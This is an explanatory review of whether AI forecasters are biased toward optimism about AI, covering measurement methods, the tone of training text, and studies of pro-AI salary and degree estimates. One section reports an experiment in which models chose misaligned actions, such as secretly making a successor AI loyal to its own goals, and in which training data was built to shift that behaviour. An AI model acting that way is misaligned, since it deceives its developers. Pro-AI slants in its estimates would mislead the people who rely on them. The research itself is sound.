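# Would advanced AI forecasters be systematically optimistic about AI?

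## What it means for a forecaster to be optimistic about AI

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or with search and other tools, used to estimate probabilities or quantities for events whose outcomes are not yet available to it. Language models are programs that continue text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these forecasters to predict elections, prices and wars, and increasingly AI itself, including when it will gain a given ability, what that ability will be worth, and how likely AI is to do great harm. The companies that sell AI also build the models, and much of the text the models are trained on promotes AI, so there is some reason to suspect that their forecasts lean towards good news about AI. Testing this requires a careful definition of "optimistic" and a way to measure it.

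### How a language model produces a probability

In the simplest setup, the model receives a question and replies with a number. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave three models the title and background of each question, asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and told them not to explain it. A model produces this number the same way it produces any other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one. Nothing in this process guarantees that events forecast at 0.73 happen 73% of the time.

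Working forecasters add steps. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy, runs tournaments for AI forecasters and has published the prompt that its own entries used in spring 2026. The prompt gives the model the question, the exact criteria that will settle it, today's date and a news service's summary of recent articles. Before giving a percentage, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "No" and one that ends in "Yes". According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, builders commonly run the model several times, combine the answers, and then recalibrate them using a curve fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. The best of these systems now come close to professional forecasters.

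Any of these steps can change a forecast about AI. The Metaculus prompt reminds the model that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome", which favors later dates for AI milestones. Recalibrating on questions from every field would reduce a bias that affects all the forecaster's answers, but would leave most of a bias that affects only those about AI. A finding about a model on its own may therefore not hold when the same model is given news and a long prompt.

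### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large amount of internet text (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024). After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. Over many repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts and the usual ways of writing about the future. The procedure doesn't favour true statements over common ones. If most writers predict that upcoming AI products will succeed, success becomes the more likely continuation, whether or not the products succeeded. The model also has no information from after the text's cutoff date unless a search tool supplies it. Researchers call the pretrained model a base model.

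A base model makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further into a chat model, partly through preference training. In the classic version, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. Other versions skip the second model, or have a model judge answers against written principles. Preference training suits forecasts badly, because a rater comparing two answers about AI in 2030 cannot know which will come true and has to judge them by tone, detail and apparent good sense. The model is then rewarded for how its forecasts read. Developers can instead reward a model for accuracy on questions whose answers are already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several projects that do so, but these are specialised forecasters and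 most people consult a general chat model.

### Optimism as psychologists define it

Affective Brain Lab's *Prediction and Optimism* gives psychologists' usual account of human optimism, which is that people overestimate the likelihood of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, whatever their culture, age or gender. Researchers measure optimism in two ways. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* adopts earlier reviewers' definition of absolute optimism as an estimate more favorable than an objective standard, such as the real odds of winning a lottery. Comparative optimism is a belief that one's own chances are better than the average person's.

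Most of the human evidence is comparative, and *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) argues that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic. Participants rate their risk of a disease from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Researchers read an average below zero as optimism, but a group that makes no mistakes can produce one. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. The 6% circle +3, the other 94% circle −1, and the average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76. In five studies that controlled for such artifacts, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism. Their criticism applies to the comparative method and leaves open whether people are optimistic in absolute terms. For AI forecasters, it is a reason to compare forecasts with outcomes wherever outcomes exist, and to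 work out what an unbiased forecaster would have scored on the same test.

Human optimism also depends on whose future people are considering. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* (Wang, Mert and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey expected good things for themselves and bad things for their country. Chinese participants expected both to go well. The future of AI is more like a country's future than a personal one, so a model that copied human attitudes might just as easily be pessimistic about AI. Models also do not seem strongly optimistic in general. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. Optimism bias was among the weaker ones, with far less effect than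 a question's wording or a number mentioned beforehand. Those models are now old, however, and a decision about a marketing budget is quite different from a forecast about AI.

### Pace, benefits and risk

"Optimistic about AI" can describe three different errors. Optimism about pace means expecting AI to advance or spread faster than it does. Optimism about benefits means overestimating the gains from AI, such as increases in pay, growth or adoption. Optimism about risk means underestimating the probability or size of harm from AI.

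The same forecaster can make these errors in opposite directions. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that AI systems will do nearly all AI research by 2028. She therefore expects too little time to test safeguards, and puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 20%. If automating research then takes until 2035, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was closer to 2%, she was too optimistic about pace and too pessimistic about risk, and the first mistake caused the second. A colleague who expected AI to stall, and so saw little risk, would make the reverse mistakes if AI sped up. A single "optimism score" averaged over both topics could be near zero for either of them.

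The sign of an optimistic error changes with the topic and with the form of the question:

| Optimism about | Typical question | Optimistic error |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Will the system arrive by a given date? | Probability too high |
| Pace | In which year will it arrive? | Year too early |
| Benefits | How much will it add to output or pay? | Amount too high |
| Risk | Will it cause a given harm? | Probability too low |

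### Signed error, calibration and the Brier score

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, which Spiro codes as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 then has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. Even a perfect forecaster makes such errors on single questions, but they average out to about zero over many questions. An average that stays away from zero shows that the forecaster leans in one direction.

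A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events it puts at 30% should occur. Schoenegger and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, squaring the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the squares with more weight on fuller bins. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a bin with an average forecast of 30% has a squared gap of 0.01 whether the events happened 20% or 40% of the time. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) object to calibration measures because a uniformly optimistic model, a uniformly pessimistic one, and one that is neither can all get the same score.

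The Brier score, the most common measure of forecasting accuracy, has the same blind spot. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

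q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. For q = 0.2, the expected score is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 whether p is 0.3 or 0.1. If the event is the arrival of a new AI system, the forecaster at 0.3 overestimates its probability and the one at 0.1 underestimates it. Their Brier scores would not distinguish them however many questions of this kind they answered, but their average signed errors, +0.1 and −0.1, would.

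In the example, forecasting ten percentage points too high on every question adds only 0.01 to a score of 0.16, so a forecaster can rank well on accuracy and still lean noticeably. Average signed error can hide inaccuracy, because large errors in opposite directions cancel. It also takes many questions to detect a lean this way. Where q = 0.2, a single signed error has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average over 64 questions has a standard error of 0.05, and a ten-point lean is only two standard errors from zero. A 2021 analysis of human forecasts on Metaculus covered 64 AI questions and, according to Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Questions about AI also tend to resolve together, since one strong release can settle several of them, so 64 of them provide less information than 64 independent questions would.

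### Yes-bias

A positive average error on AI questions may not reflect optimism about AI. It could also come from yes-bias, a tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question names, good or bad. Yes-bias resembles acquiescence bias, survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Forecasting questions about technology are mostly about whether something will arrive, such as whether a company will release a model by June or a system will pass a test by the end of the year, so "yes" means progress. A forecaster that adds ten percentage points to the probability of every named outcome will have an average signed error of about +0.1 on these questions, which makes it look as if it overestimates the speed of AI progress. On questions about whether AI will cause a given disaster, the same bias looks like pessimism about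 risk. A forecaster with only this yes-bias therefore appears to expect both rapid progress and great danger, even though its bias doesn't come from any view about AI.

Ignorance alone can have a similar effect. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No", and Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* put the share on the site's main feed at about 70%. A forecaster that knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have had an average signed error of +0.17 in that tournament. Partial knowledge has a milder effect. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so noise pulls the average estimate towards the middle of the scale. As Harris and colleagues point out, people with no bias will therefore overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones on average.

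Whether models favour "yes" depends on the model and the task. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, first with a neutral choice (is this clause valid or void?) and then with a yes-or-no question (is this clause valid?). In English, the yes-or-no wording shifted the models' answers towards "no". Most models shifted this way even when they were asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Classifying a clause differs from predicting an event, though, and in forecasting the reported bias has so far been towards "yes".

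Asking a model about both success and failure can separate optimism from a bias toward answering yes, but only if the formula combines the two answers correctly. Cho and Koshiyama ask for the probability of success and, separately, of failure, and define "skew" as P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), in percentage points. A model that gives 60% to both has a skew of 60 − 40 = +20, which counts as optimism even though the model favours neither outcome. Subtracting the failure estimate from the success estimate would cancel a yes-bias that raises both equally. The difference would still need to be compared with a benchmark, since success may really be more likely than failure.

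### The hypothesis, and what would count as evidence

The case for expecting optimism rests on three pressures. First, companies, investors and enthusiasts write a great deal about what AI will soon do, and their failed predictions seldom get as much coverage as the original announcements. During pretraining, models learn from this text in proportion to its volume. Second, raters cannot yet check forecasts against outcomes, and may prefer hopeful, helpful-sounding answers to discouraging ones. Third, developers choose the training data, the raters' instructions and the tests a model must pass before release, and they benefit when users expect AI to be powerful, valuable and safe. These pressures can create a bias that no one intends, as long as no one with a say in the process loses by it. If this account is right, AI forecasters should predict AI advances too early, overestimate the benefits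 and underestimate the dangers, and consulting another company's model would offer little protection because the pressures are common across the industry.

Other influences work against optimism. The same training text contains warnings from AI researchers, critical journalism and decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Developers also train chat models to be cautious, hedge and mention dangers, which could raise the risks they state and lower the gains. Outdated knowledge may matter most for forecasts of how fast AI will progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on one benchmark, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their pretraining text aged, and that access to news articles reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. In most fields, old information makes forecasts less accurate without biasing them in a particular direction,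 but AI abilities have risen quickly, so a model that mistakes last year's systems for the current ones will tend to forecast too little progress.

Forecasts that are too high on questions about the arrival and benefits of AI, and too low on questions about its harms, would support the hypothesis. The errors on arrival and benefits should also be larger than the same forecaster's errors on comparable questions about other subjects, and should persist when the wording is reversed. A stronger lean in chat models than in their base models would suggest that the later training is the cause, while an equal lean would suggest that the cause is the text both were trained on. It would count against the hypothesis if the forecaster's errors on AI were no larger than its errors on other subjects, if it favored "yes" whichever way a question was worded, if it underestimated progress, or if it overestimated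 harm.

Optimism and pessimism are both hard to measure, for two reasons. First, an unbiased forecaster will look pessimistic about pace in years when AI advances faster than nearly everyone expected, and optimistic in years when it disappoints, so a result from a single period reflects the period as much as the forecaster. Second, forecasts of the most serious risks can't be compared with an observed outcome. A model's estimate of the chance of human extinction may be higher or lower than experts' estimates, but the gap measures only disagreement, and the experts may be wrong.

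## What the training text says about AI

A language model can pick up optimism about AI from its pretraining text only if that text is optimistic about AI on balance and its tone affects the probabilities the model gives. Researchers have measured the tone of several kinds of writing about AI and found that company statements are far more positive than North American newspapers. Much less is known about whether tone affects a model's probabilities. In the most relevant experiment, researchers changed the text about AI in models' training data and tested how the models behaved, but did not ask them for forecasts.

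### Which pages the text comes from

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves copies of public web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned Common Crawl text by type of page. A large model labelled a sample of pages, and a small model trained on those labels classified the rest. Personal blogs made up the largest share of the text, at 22.9%. The four types of page that exist mainly to sell something or to present an organisation well made up 18.8% in total. Promotion also makes up 12–20% of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian web collections described in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026).

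Developers usually filter such text before training on it, which changes the mix considerably. Wettig and colleagues examined two common filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and DCLM keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
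| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "About" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| *These four together* | *18.8%* | *8.6%* | *5.1%* |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Open advertising is therefore a small part of the training text left after filtering. Enthusiasm in blogs, forums and research papers gets through the filters more easily. However, the percentages cover pages on every subject, so they don't measure how much of the text about AI is promotional. That share could well be higher, because companies sell AI in a way they don't sell history or religion.

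### How companies, researchers and journalists write about AI

Some positivity is normal in any text. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) asked native speakers of ten languages to rate common words from sad to happy. In every collection of text they examined, the typical word was rated happier than neutral. So a positive tone about AI is informative only when it is more positive than the tone of comparable writing about other things.

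Company executives are more often optimistic than pessimistic about AI when they speak to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* examined earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies report to investors. It found that 95% of the sentences about productivity that involved AI described productivity as increasing, compared with 75% of those that did not involve AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* found less optimism because it covers every sentence that mentions AI. More than 30% of these were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. Neither result shows that the executives were wrong, since AI may raise productivity more than other investments do, but executives have a reason to sound confident in front of investors.

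Company filings contain a different distortion, because mentions of AI have grown faster than reports of its use. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, counted passages about AI in the filings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of these passages per 100 filings rose 6.3-fold, while the number reporting actual use rose only 3.3-fold, so their share of all AI passages fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth came from general or unclear statements, and little of it from plans or trials. If reports of actual use are the better guide to adoption, a model that judged adoption by how often companies mention AI would overestimate the growth in adoption by a factor of almost two. Not all of the general or unclear statements are promotional, though, because filings also discuss risks.

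*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) counted sensational words, such as those stressing a result's novelty or importance, in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, faster than in papers from other fields. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of 25 million biomedical abstracts in which positive words also became more common over four decades. An abstract that calls its method groundbreaking overstates one paper's contribution, which is quite different from claiming that AI will transform the economy by 2030. But a model that took many such abstracts at face value might still conclude that machine learning was advancing faster than it was.

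Journalists are more critical, at least in North America. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to classify the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33.1% of the articles were negative, against 12.8–14.7% in the other regions. North American articles also drew lessons about risk, greed and exploitation more often. Yet in all four regions, AI got better press than the subjects of 4,000 comparison articles from the same news organisations, of which 40.8% were negative in North America and 14.9–24.5% elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the comparison articles came from a search for "AI" and many mentioned it in passing.

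Coverage also varied by industry. North American articles were mostly favourable about AI in healthcare, finance and computer chips, and expressed the most concern about AI in politics. A model that simply reproduced this coverage would be optimistic about AI in healthcare and pessimistic about AI in politics.

Promotional claims can also pass a filter when they are repeated in news coverage. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) finds that most news articles about science are positive, and cites earlier work in which exaggeration in academic press releases predicted exaggeration in the news stories that followed. The DCLM filter removes most press releases but keeps a larger share of the news stories based on them.

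### Writing about dangerous AI

The web also contains many warnings and stories about dangerous AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to remove this material from a training corpus, along with most other discussion of AI. Their blocklist flagged any page that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", the killer computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also flagged pages that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and one from a list of suspect words.

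The blocklist caught 9.30% of the pretraining text. That figure doesn't measure the share of text about AI, let alone about dangerous AI, because Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. A page containing both "robot" and "goals" could be flagged. They removed one podcast transcript that discussed war with a second human-like species and advertised a free course on networking.

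Warnings about AI mostly concern its risks and promotion mostly concerns its benefits, so the two don't simply cancel out. Both may encourage a forecaster to expect fast progress, since people who warn that AI could soon escape human control usually expect powerful AI soon. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Tice and colleagues used as source material for their test questions, is both a warning and a forecast of very rapid progress.

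### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of general web text, then 50 billion of longer and higher-quality material. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

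- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read text from which the blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, with other pages repeated to fill the gap.
- The misconduct model read the unfiltered text plus documents in which an AI chose a harmful action, which made up about 1% of its training text.
- The good-conduct model read the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well.

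Other language models wrote the added documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. They also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers told the model that it was an AI, asked what it would do, and recorded how often it picked the "misaligned" action, the one that served the AI against its developers' or users' wishes. They varied the wording and swapped the order of the answers, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. The added documents were based on 2,671 of the dilemmas. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether what the model learned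 from the documents carried over to new situations.

All four models then went through the same training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after this training.

| Model | Matched dilemmas, before | New dilemmas, before | Matched dilemmas, after | New dilemmas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
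| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misconduct | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good-conduct | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Removing ordinary web text about AI lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%, so that text had made the models behave somewhat worse. Adding examples of good conduct had a much larger effect, even with the web's warnings about AI and stories of killer robots left in the training text. The improvement also appeared on new dilemmas, so the models had not merely memorised answers. Adding examples of misconduct raised the misaligned share by only six percentage points on the matched dilemmas and not at all on the new ones.

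Later training reduced the differences without removing them. On the matched dilemmas, the gap between the unfiltered and good-conduct models shrank from 36 points to 22. The misconduct model ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Further training on programming and multiple-choice questions left the rates roughly unchanged.

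Timing also mattered. In a separate version, the researchers left out the misconduct documents until the end, then trained the model on one billion more tokens, half of them from those documents. This model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and still did so 46% of the time after later training. Half a billion tokens at the end made the model more misaligned than ten times as many spread throughout training. If tone works the same way, a small amount of text about AI that developers add late could matter more than most of the text from the web.

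Two other results suggest that the effect is narrow. Training models on fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than training them on documents about specific high-stakes choices. The added documents also barely changed the models' scores on a standard personality test covering traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Since pleasant portrayals of AI did not affect everything the models did, there is some reason to doubt that a promotional tone would affect their forecasts.

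Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, and their models are far weaker than current commercial ones. Their later training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The largest effects, such as the fall from 45% to 9%, are too big for these limitations to easily explain.

### From behaviour to forecasts

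The experiment measured how a model acts when told that it is an AI, not what it predicts about AI. A model might accept being shut down in every dilemma and still estimate a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. None of the dilemmas were about how soon AI will reach some ability or how much it will raise wages.

A pretrained model answers by continuing text, so its choice in a dilemma partly reflects what it predicts an AI would do in that position. Training on documents about well-behaved AI might therefore also make the model more optimistic about risk. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

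A direct test would vary the tone of training text about AI and then measure the model's forecasts. Researchers could take a base model trained on filtered text and train three copies of it on an extra billion tokens each, half of them from documents about AI. The three sets of documents would report the same events, dates and figures, but one would read like press releases, one like an encyclopedia and one like a series of warnings. The facts have to match because real promotional text also reports more successes, and a model that raised its forecasts after reading about more successes would be responding correctly to evidence.

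The researchers would then ask each copy to forecast the pace, benefits and harms of AI, and would also ask every question in reverse to detect a tendency to answer yes. They would ask similar questions about other technologies, such as batteries or vaccines, to check whether the documents had made the copy more optimistic in general. They would repeat the questions after preference training to see how much of any difference remained.

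Such a test would not have to wait for the events. Suppose the promotional copy gives a probability p₁ and the neutral copy p₀ for the same event, whose outcome y is 1 or 0. The difference between their signed errors is

(p₁ − y) − (p₀ − y) = p₁ − p₀.

Researchers could measure the effect of tone by comparing the copies' forecasts without knowing the outcome, even on questions about human extinction. They would need outcomes only to learn which copy was closer to the truth. Cost is not a serious obstacle either. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000, and an extra billion tokens would add less than 0.2% to that training. The harder problem is that a model of this size is likely to forecast badly. If all three copies answered close to 50% whatever text they were trained on, researchers would learn little about larger models.

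### When models write the training text

Language models now write a good deal of the web text that later models will learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages Common Crawl could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share is higher among newer sites and pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) reports that roughly 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives the same figure for pages in a July 2026 crawl that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

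This creates a possible loop. A chat model that writes a little too warmly about AI helps to fill the web with product descriptions and articles in that tone. The next model learns from them, adds some warmth of its own and writes the next batch. A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Let h be the average tone of human writing about AI, a the share of the training text that models wrote, and b the extra warmth that each new model adds. If the current model writes with tone m, the next one writes with tone

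(1 − a)h + am + b.

Over many generations, the models' warmth settles at h + b/(1 − a). With a at 24%, the loop increases the warmth that models add themselves by about a third. With a at 40%, which the web would reach in two more years at the current rate, the increase is two thirds. The loop therefore amplifies a bias only up to a limit, and if models add no warmth of their own (b = 0), there is no bias to amplify.

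The same formula shows how long the models' enthusiasm would last if people became less hopeful about AI. Each new generation keeps a fraction a of the gap between the models' tone and the level it is approaching. If a is 24%, less than 6% of the gap remains after two generations. Model-written text could preserve the enthusiasm only if it came to dominate the training data. The calculation omits a good deal, including that people who read cheerful AI text may start to write more cheerfully themselves, which would raise h.

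The evidence that models make text more positive is suggestive. Dolezal and colleagues gave AI-written and AI-assisted websites an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of site that use AI, since a shop's website is usually positive whoever writes it. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared human news articles with AI rewrites and found that the rewrites had more extreme sentiment, which can be positive or negative. Both studies measured general tone, so neither shows that models write more positively about AI than people do, which would have to be true for the loop to work.

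It is also unclear how much of this text reaches new models. The two least-linked groups of websites account for 78.8% of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured, and they consist largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Filters that remove product pages will discard many of these sites. The DCLM filter could favour the rest, because it selects pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, and pages written by a chat model are likely to resemble those conversations more than most human writing does.

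## Estimates of AI salaries and AI degrees

Official US records cover pay and degrees awarded both in AI and in very similar areas of computing, so researchers can use them to check whether language models overrate AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate such figures, and all eleven erred more in AI's favour. The degree result is reasonable evidence of a lean, though the lean is probably smaller than the headline number. The salary result is harder to interpret, because the official figure is a legal minimum that would hardly change if employers paid extra for AI skills.

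Both tasks asked the models to estimate past figures, not to forecast. The degrees date from 2022–2024 and the salaries from the US government's 2023–2025 financial years, while the four commercial models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) came out in 2026. The estimates show how highly the models rate AI in the recent past, which is relevant to optimism about its benefits but not about its pace or risk. The models also had to reply with only a number, and the researchers switched their reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

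### Recommendations

Trabelsi and colleagues first asked each model for advice, using 100 questions, 25 each about investments, study, careers and start-ups. Each question requested five suggestions ranked from strongest to weakest. AI appeared in 75.18% of the 1,100 lists, and when it appeared, it usually came first (average position 1.23). It was in 99% of the lists about start-ups and 99% of those about study, but only 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

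These figures measure how prominent AI is in the models' advice. They can't show whether the advice is biased, because there is no correct list to compare it with. If AI was the best field to study in 2026, a model that ranked it first gave good advice. A test for bias would need an outcome, such as the later returns of the recommended sectors, so Trabelsi and colleagues claim only that AI is prominent.

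The wording probably raised the numbers. Every question asked what was best "right now", "currently", "at the moment", "these days" or "at present", which encourages answers about current trends. A student choosing a subject for a forty-year career needs an answer about the long term. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a parallel study, still under review, in which this kind of wording made models recommend AI more often. The topics mattered too. Ten of the start-up questions asked for ideas for software or online software services, where most new products now involve some AI. Ten of the investment questions asked about asset classes or portfolio strategies, for which AI is not a natural answer.

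### Matched salaries

For the salary test, the researchers used applications that US employers file to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. One of the eleven models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored each job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated AI work. The researchers counted titles scoring 70 or more as AI and those scoring 30 or less as non-AI, and dropped the rest. A human expert judged 200 of the titles without seeing the scores and agreed on 190.

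AI jobs differ from other jobs in many ways that affect pay, such as location and seniority. The researchers therefore sorted the applications into blocks in which every job had the same year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level (a government grade that reflects experience and responsibility). If a block held three AI jobs and five others, they kept the three AI jobs and picked three of the others at random. This produced 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI, across 655 blocks.

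Each model estimated a job's yearly salary from the year, job title, occupation, city, state, industry code and number of positions. The estimates averaged 11.03% above the official benchmark for AI jobs and 3.51% above it for the matched jobs, a difference of 7.52 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had by far the largest difference, at 18.9 points, while the other ten models averaged 6.4 points.

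Matched jobs could still differ in other details, such as the city. In a follow-up, the researchers took the 495 blocks that held exactly one AI job and one other job, and showed the models each job twice, once with its own title and once with its partner's. A software engineer's job in Austin might be relabeled as a machine learning engineer's, with everything else unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average. The official benchmarks for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.66% higher than those for their partners, so the AI title left the estimates 7.32% higher than that difference would justify (1.1017 ÷ 1.0266 ≈ 1.073).

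The follow-up shows that titles cause much of the difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI". The whole title changed, so words such as "senior" or "scientist" may have contributed.

### The salary benchmark is a legal minimum

Overestimating the benchmark is a mistake only if the benchmark is what the jobs pay. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models for the salary, but their benchmark was the "prevailing wage" for the occupation in that area. eCFR's *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?*, the text of the federal regulation, requires an employer to pay an H-1B worker at least the prevailing wage or what it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher, so the salary can exceed the benchmark.

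The Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) explains that the government calculates prevailing wages by surveying pay in each occupation and area, then setting four levels at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles. A job's level depends on the experience, education and supervision it involves. In the 2024 financial year, 63% of approved applications were at the lowest two levels, well below the median for the occupation. The department proposes to raise all four levels to bring them closer to what similar US workers earn. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that the plan reached its final White House review in November. If it takes effect, the same salary estimates for future jobs will look less inflated compared with prevailing wages.

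The benchmark formula doesn't account for an AI premium. This matters because the researchers compare AI jobs with others, and a low benchmark would be harmless only if it were equally low for both groups. They matched jobs on occupation, state, year and level, which held constant nearly everything that determines the prevailing wage. Two matched jobs in the same city will usually have the same benchmark even if one pays far more. The 2.66% difference between the paired jobs must therefore come mainly from factors that weren't matched, such as the city, the filing date and the wage survey the employer used, so it doesn't measure how much more employers pay for AI skills.

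Suppose two matched jobs both have a prevailing wage of $130,000, but one employer pays a software engineer $140,000 and the other pays a machine learning engineer $155,000. A model that guessed both salaries exactly would be 7.7% above the prevailing wage for the software job and 19.2% above it for the machine learning job. The study's measure would show the model overestimating AI jobs by 11.5 percentage points more than other jobs, a larger gap than the average for the models tested.

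The title swap has the same weakness. Changing the title but not the city, occupation or level would normally leave the prevailing wage unchanged, so almost any increase in a model's estimate would count as excessive.

The ratio of the models' salary estimates to the benchmark was 7.09% higher for AI jobs than for matched jobs. If actual pay relative to the benchmark were also about 7% higher for AI jobs, the average model would be right about the difference. A premium of that size is plausible where employers compete for scarce specialists. It would not make every model right, because the differences for individual models range from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

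The researchers could settle much of this with their own data. They kept only applications that stated a single offered wage, so they could repeat the analysis with that wage as the benchmark. The robustness checks in their salary appendix change the weighting, the error formula and the set of models, but always use the prevailing wage as the benchmark. Without a comparison against offered wages, the salary result shows that models respond strongly to AI titles, but not whether they respond too strongly.

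### Counting degrees

The degree test has a sounder benchmark because it compares estimates with the number of degrees and other awards that institutions reported. The US government's classification of courses has a separate category for artificial intelligence, which Trabelsi and colleagues compared with fifteen neighbouring categories, such as computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. They used 608 programme-years, half of them in AI, each covering one programme at one institution, at one award level, in one year. They matched AI programme-years with others by year, award level, region, the institution's size, whether it was public or private, and which band the programme's number of awards fell into the previous year. They also gave the models the previous year's number.

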